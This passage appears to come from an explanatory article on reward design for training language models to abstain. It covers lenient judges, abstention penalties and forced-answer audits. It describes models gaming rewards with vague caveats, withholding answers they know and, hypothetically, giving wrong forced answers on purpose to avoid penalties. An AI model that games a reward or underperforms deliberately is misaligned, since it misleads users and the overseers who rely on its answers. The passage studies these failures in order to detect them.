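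Few studies have measured this kind of gaming directly. Ellinger and Groh's empty answers, such as "was written by an author", show that a score for truth alone can favour vague replies, but the researchers wrote those answers themselves. Damani and colleagues trained a model to explain its doubts before stating its confidence. On mathematics problems, its explanations stayed generic and often didn't refer to particular steps. The reward scored only the answer, the confidence and the format, so a specific explanation raised the reward only if it improved the stated confidence.

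To get better ones, they first trained the model on 500 explanations written by DeepSeek-R1. This improved calibration but lowered accuracy on other subjects from 50.9% to 43.8%. Even good explanations of this kind would lack a verification step, because in the longer of their two prompts they told the model not to suggest ways to fix its response.

If a judge is too lenient, generic advice can earn a higher reward than a specific suggestion. Suppose a bare abstention earns 0.3 and an admission with accepted content earns 1, as in Abstain-R1. If the judge accepts generic advice 60% of the time, that advice earns 0.72 on average. A specific suggestion that is right half the time earns an average of 0.65, even if the judge accepts every correct one. Training would therefore favour "consult local archives" over naming the bridge register.

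Penalising wrong suggestions makes this worse. If each wrong suggestion also loses 0.5 points, a specific suggestion must be right at least 77% of the time to score better than generic advice. If the judge accepts generic advice only 10% of the time, that threshold falls to 48%, even with the penalty. A developer should make the judge stricter about generic content before adding a penalty for specific mistakes.

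One easy way to test the judge is to attach the advice from one reply to an unrelated question. If the judge still accepts "consult local archives" when the question is about a different bridge, a painter or a battle, it is rewarding advice that requires no knowledge of the subject.

### How well do the safeguards work?

Training needs to include answerable questions, since a model trained only on unanswerable ones would learn to abstain every time. But the right mix depends on the model. Zhang, Fan and colleagues made 30% of the training questions unanswerable and gave no reward for abstaining. A model trained without the search examples abstained on 52% of test questions, while one trained on them abstained on 2%.

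The mix of easy and hard questions also has to suit the penalty for wrong answers. In the example where the model has a 90% chance of being right on easy questions and a 20% chance on hard ones, a penalty of 1 means that answering every question gains points on average only if more than 43% of the questions are easy. With a penalty of 4.5, more than 88% must be easy. A developer can check this before training by having the model answer every question and calculating its average score.

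A penalty for abstaining on answerable questions cut Abstain-R1's false admissions of ignorance from 36% to 20%, but it also meant that inventing a date for the bridge earned a higher reward than admitting ignorance. AWA-RL reduces this problem by basing its rewards on which questions the model can answer, though its initial estimates require extra computing and can go out of date.

Giving credit only for specific, checked content would remove the reward for stock caveats, but the evidence for this approach is mostly indirect. The collapse under Wei and colleagues' rule-based checker suggests that strictness can backfire, so developers should measure how often the checker rejects good content as well as how often it accepts bad content.

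The most direct test for over-abstention is a forced-answer audit, in which the tester asks for the model's best guess after it abstains. Some current tests already do this. Che and colleagues sampled 256 forced answers per question, enough to easily tell knowledge from luck. If a model that says "I don't know" gives 1927 in 240 of 256 attempts, it had an answer and withheld it. Comparing the results with results from before training shows whether the training caused the problem.

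The same audit could detect evasive content. If the model gives 1880 to 2000 as the range for the bridge's opening, the tester can ask for its best 20-year range. If it suggests local archives, the tester can ask which office to call first. If these forced replies are usually right, the model could have given more useful answers at first.

The results of such audits should not affect the reward. If training penalised every abstention followed by a correct forced answer, the model could avoid the penalty by deliberately giving wrong forced answers.
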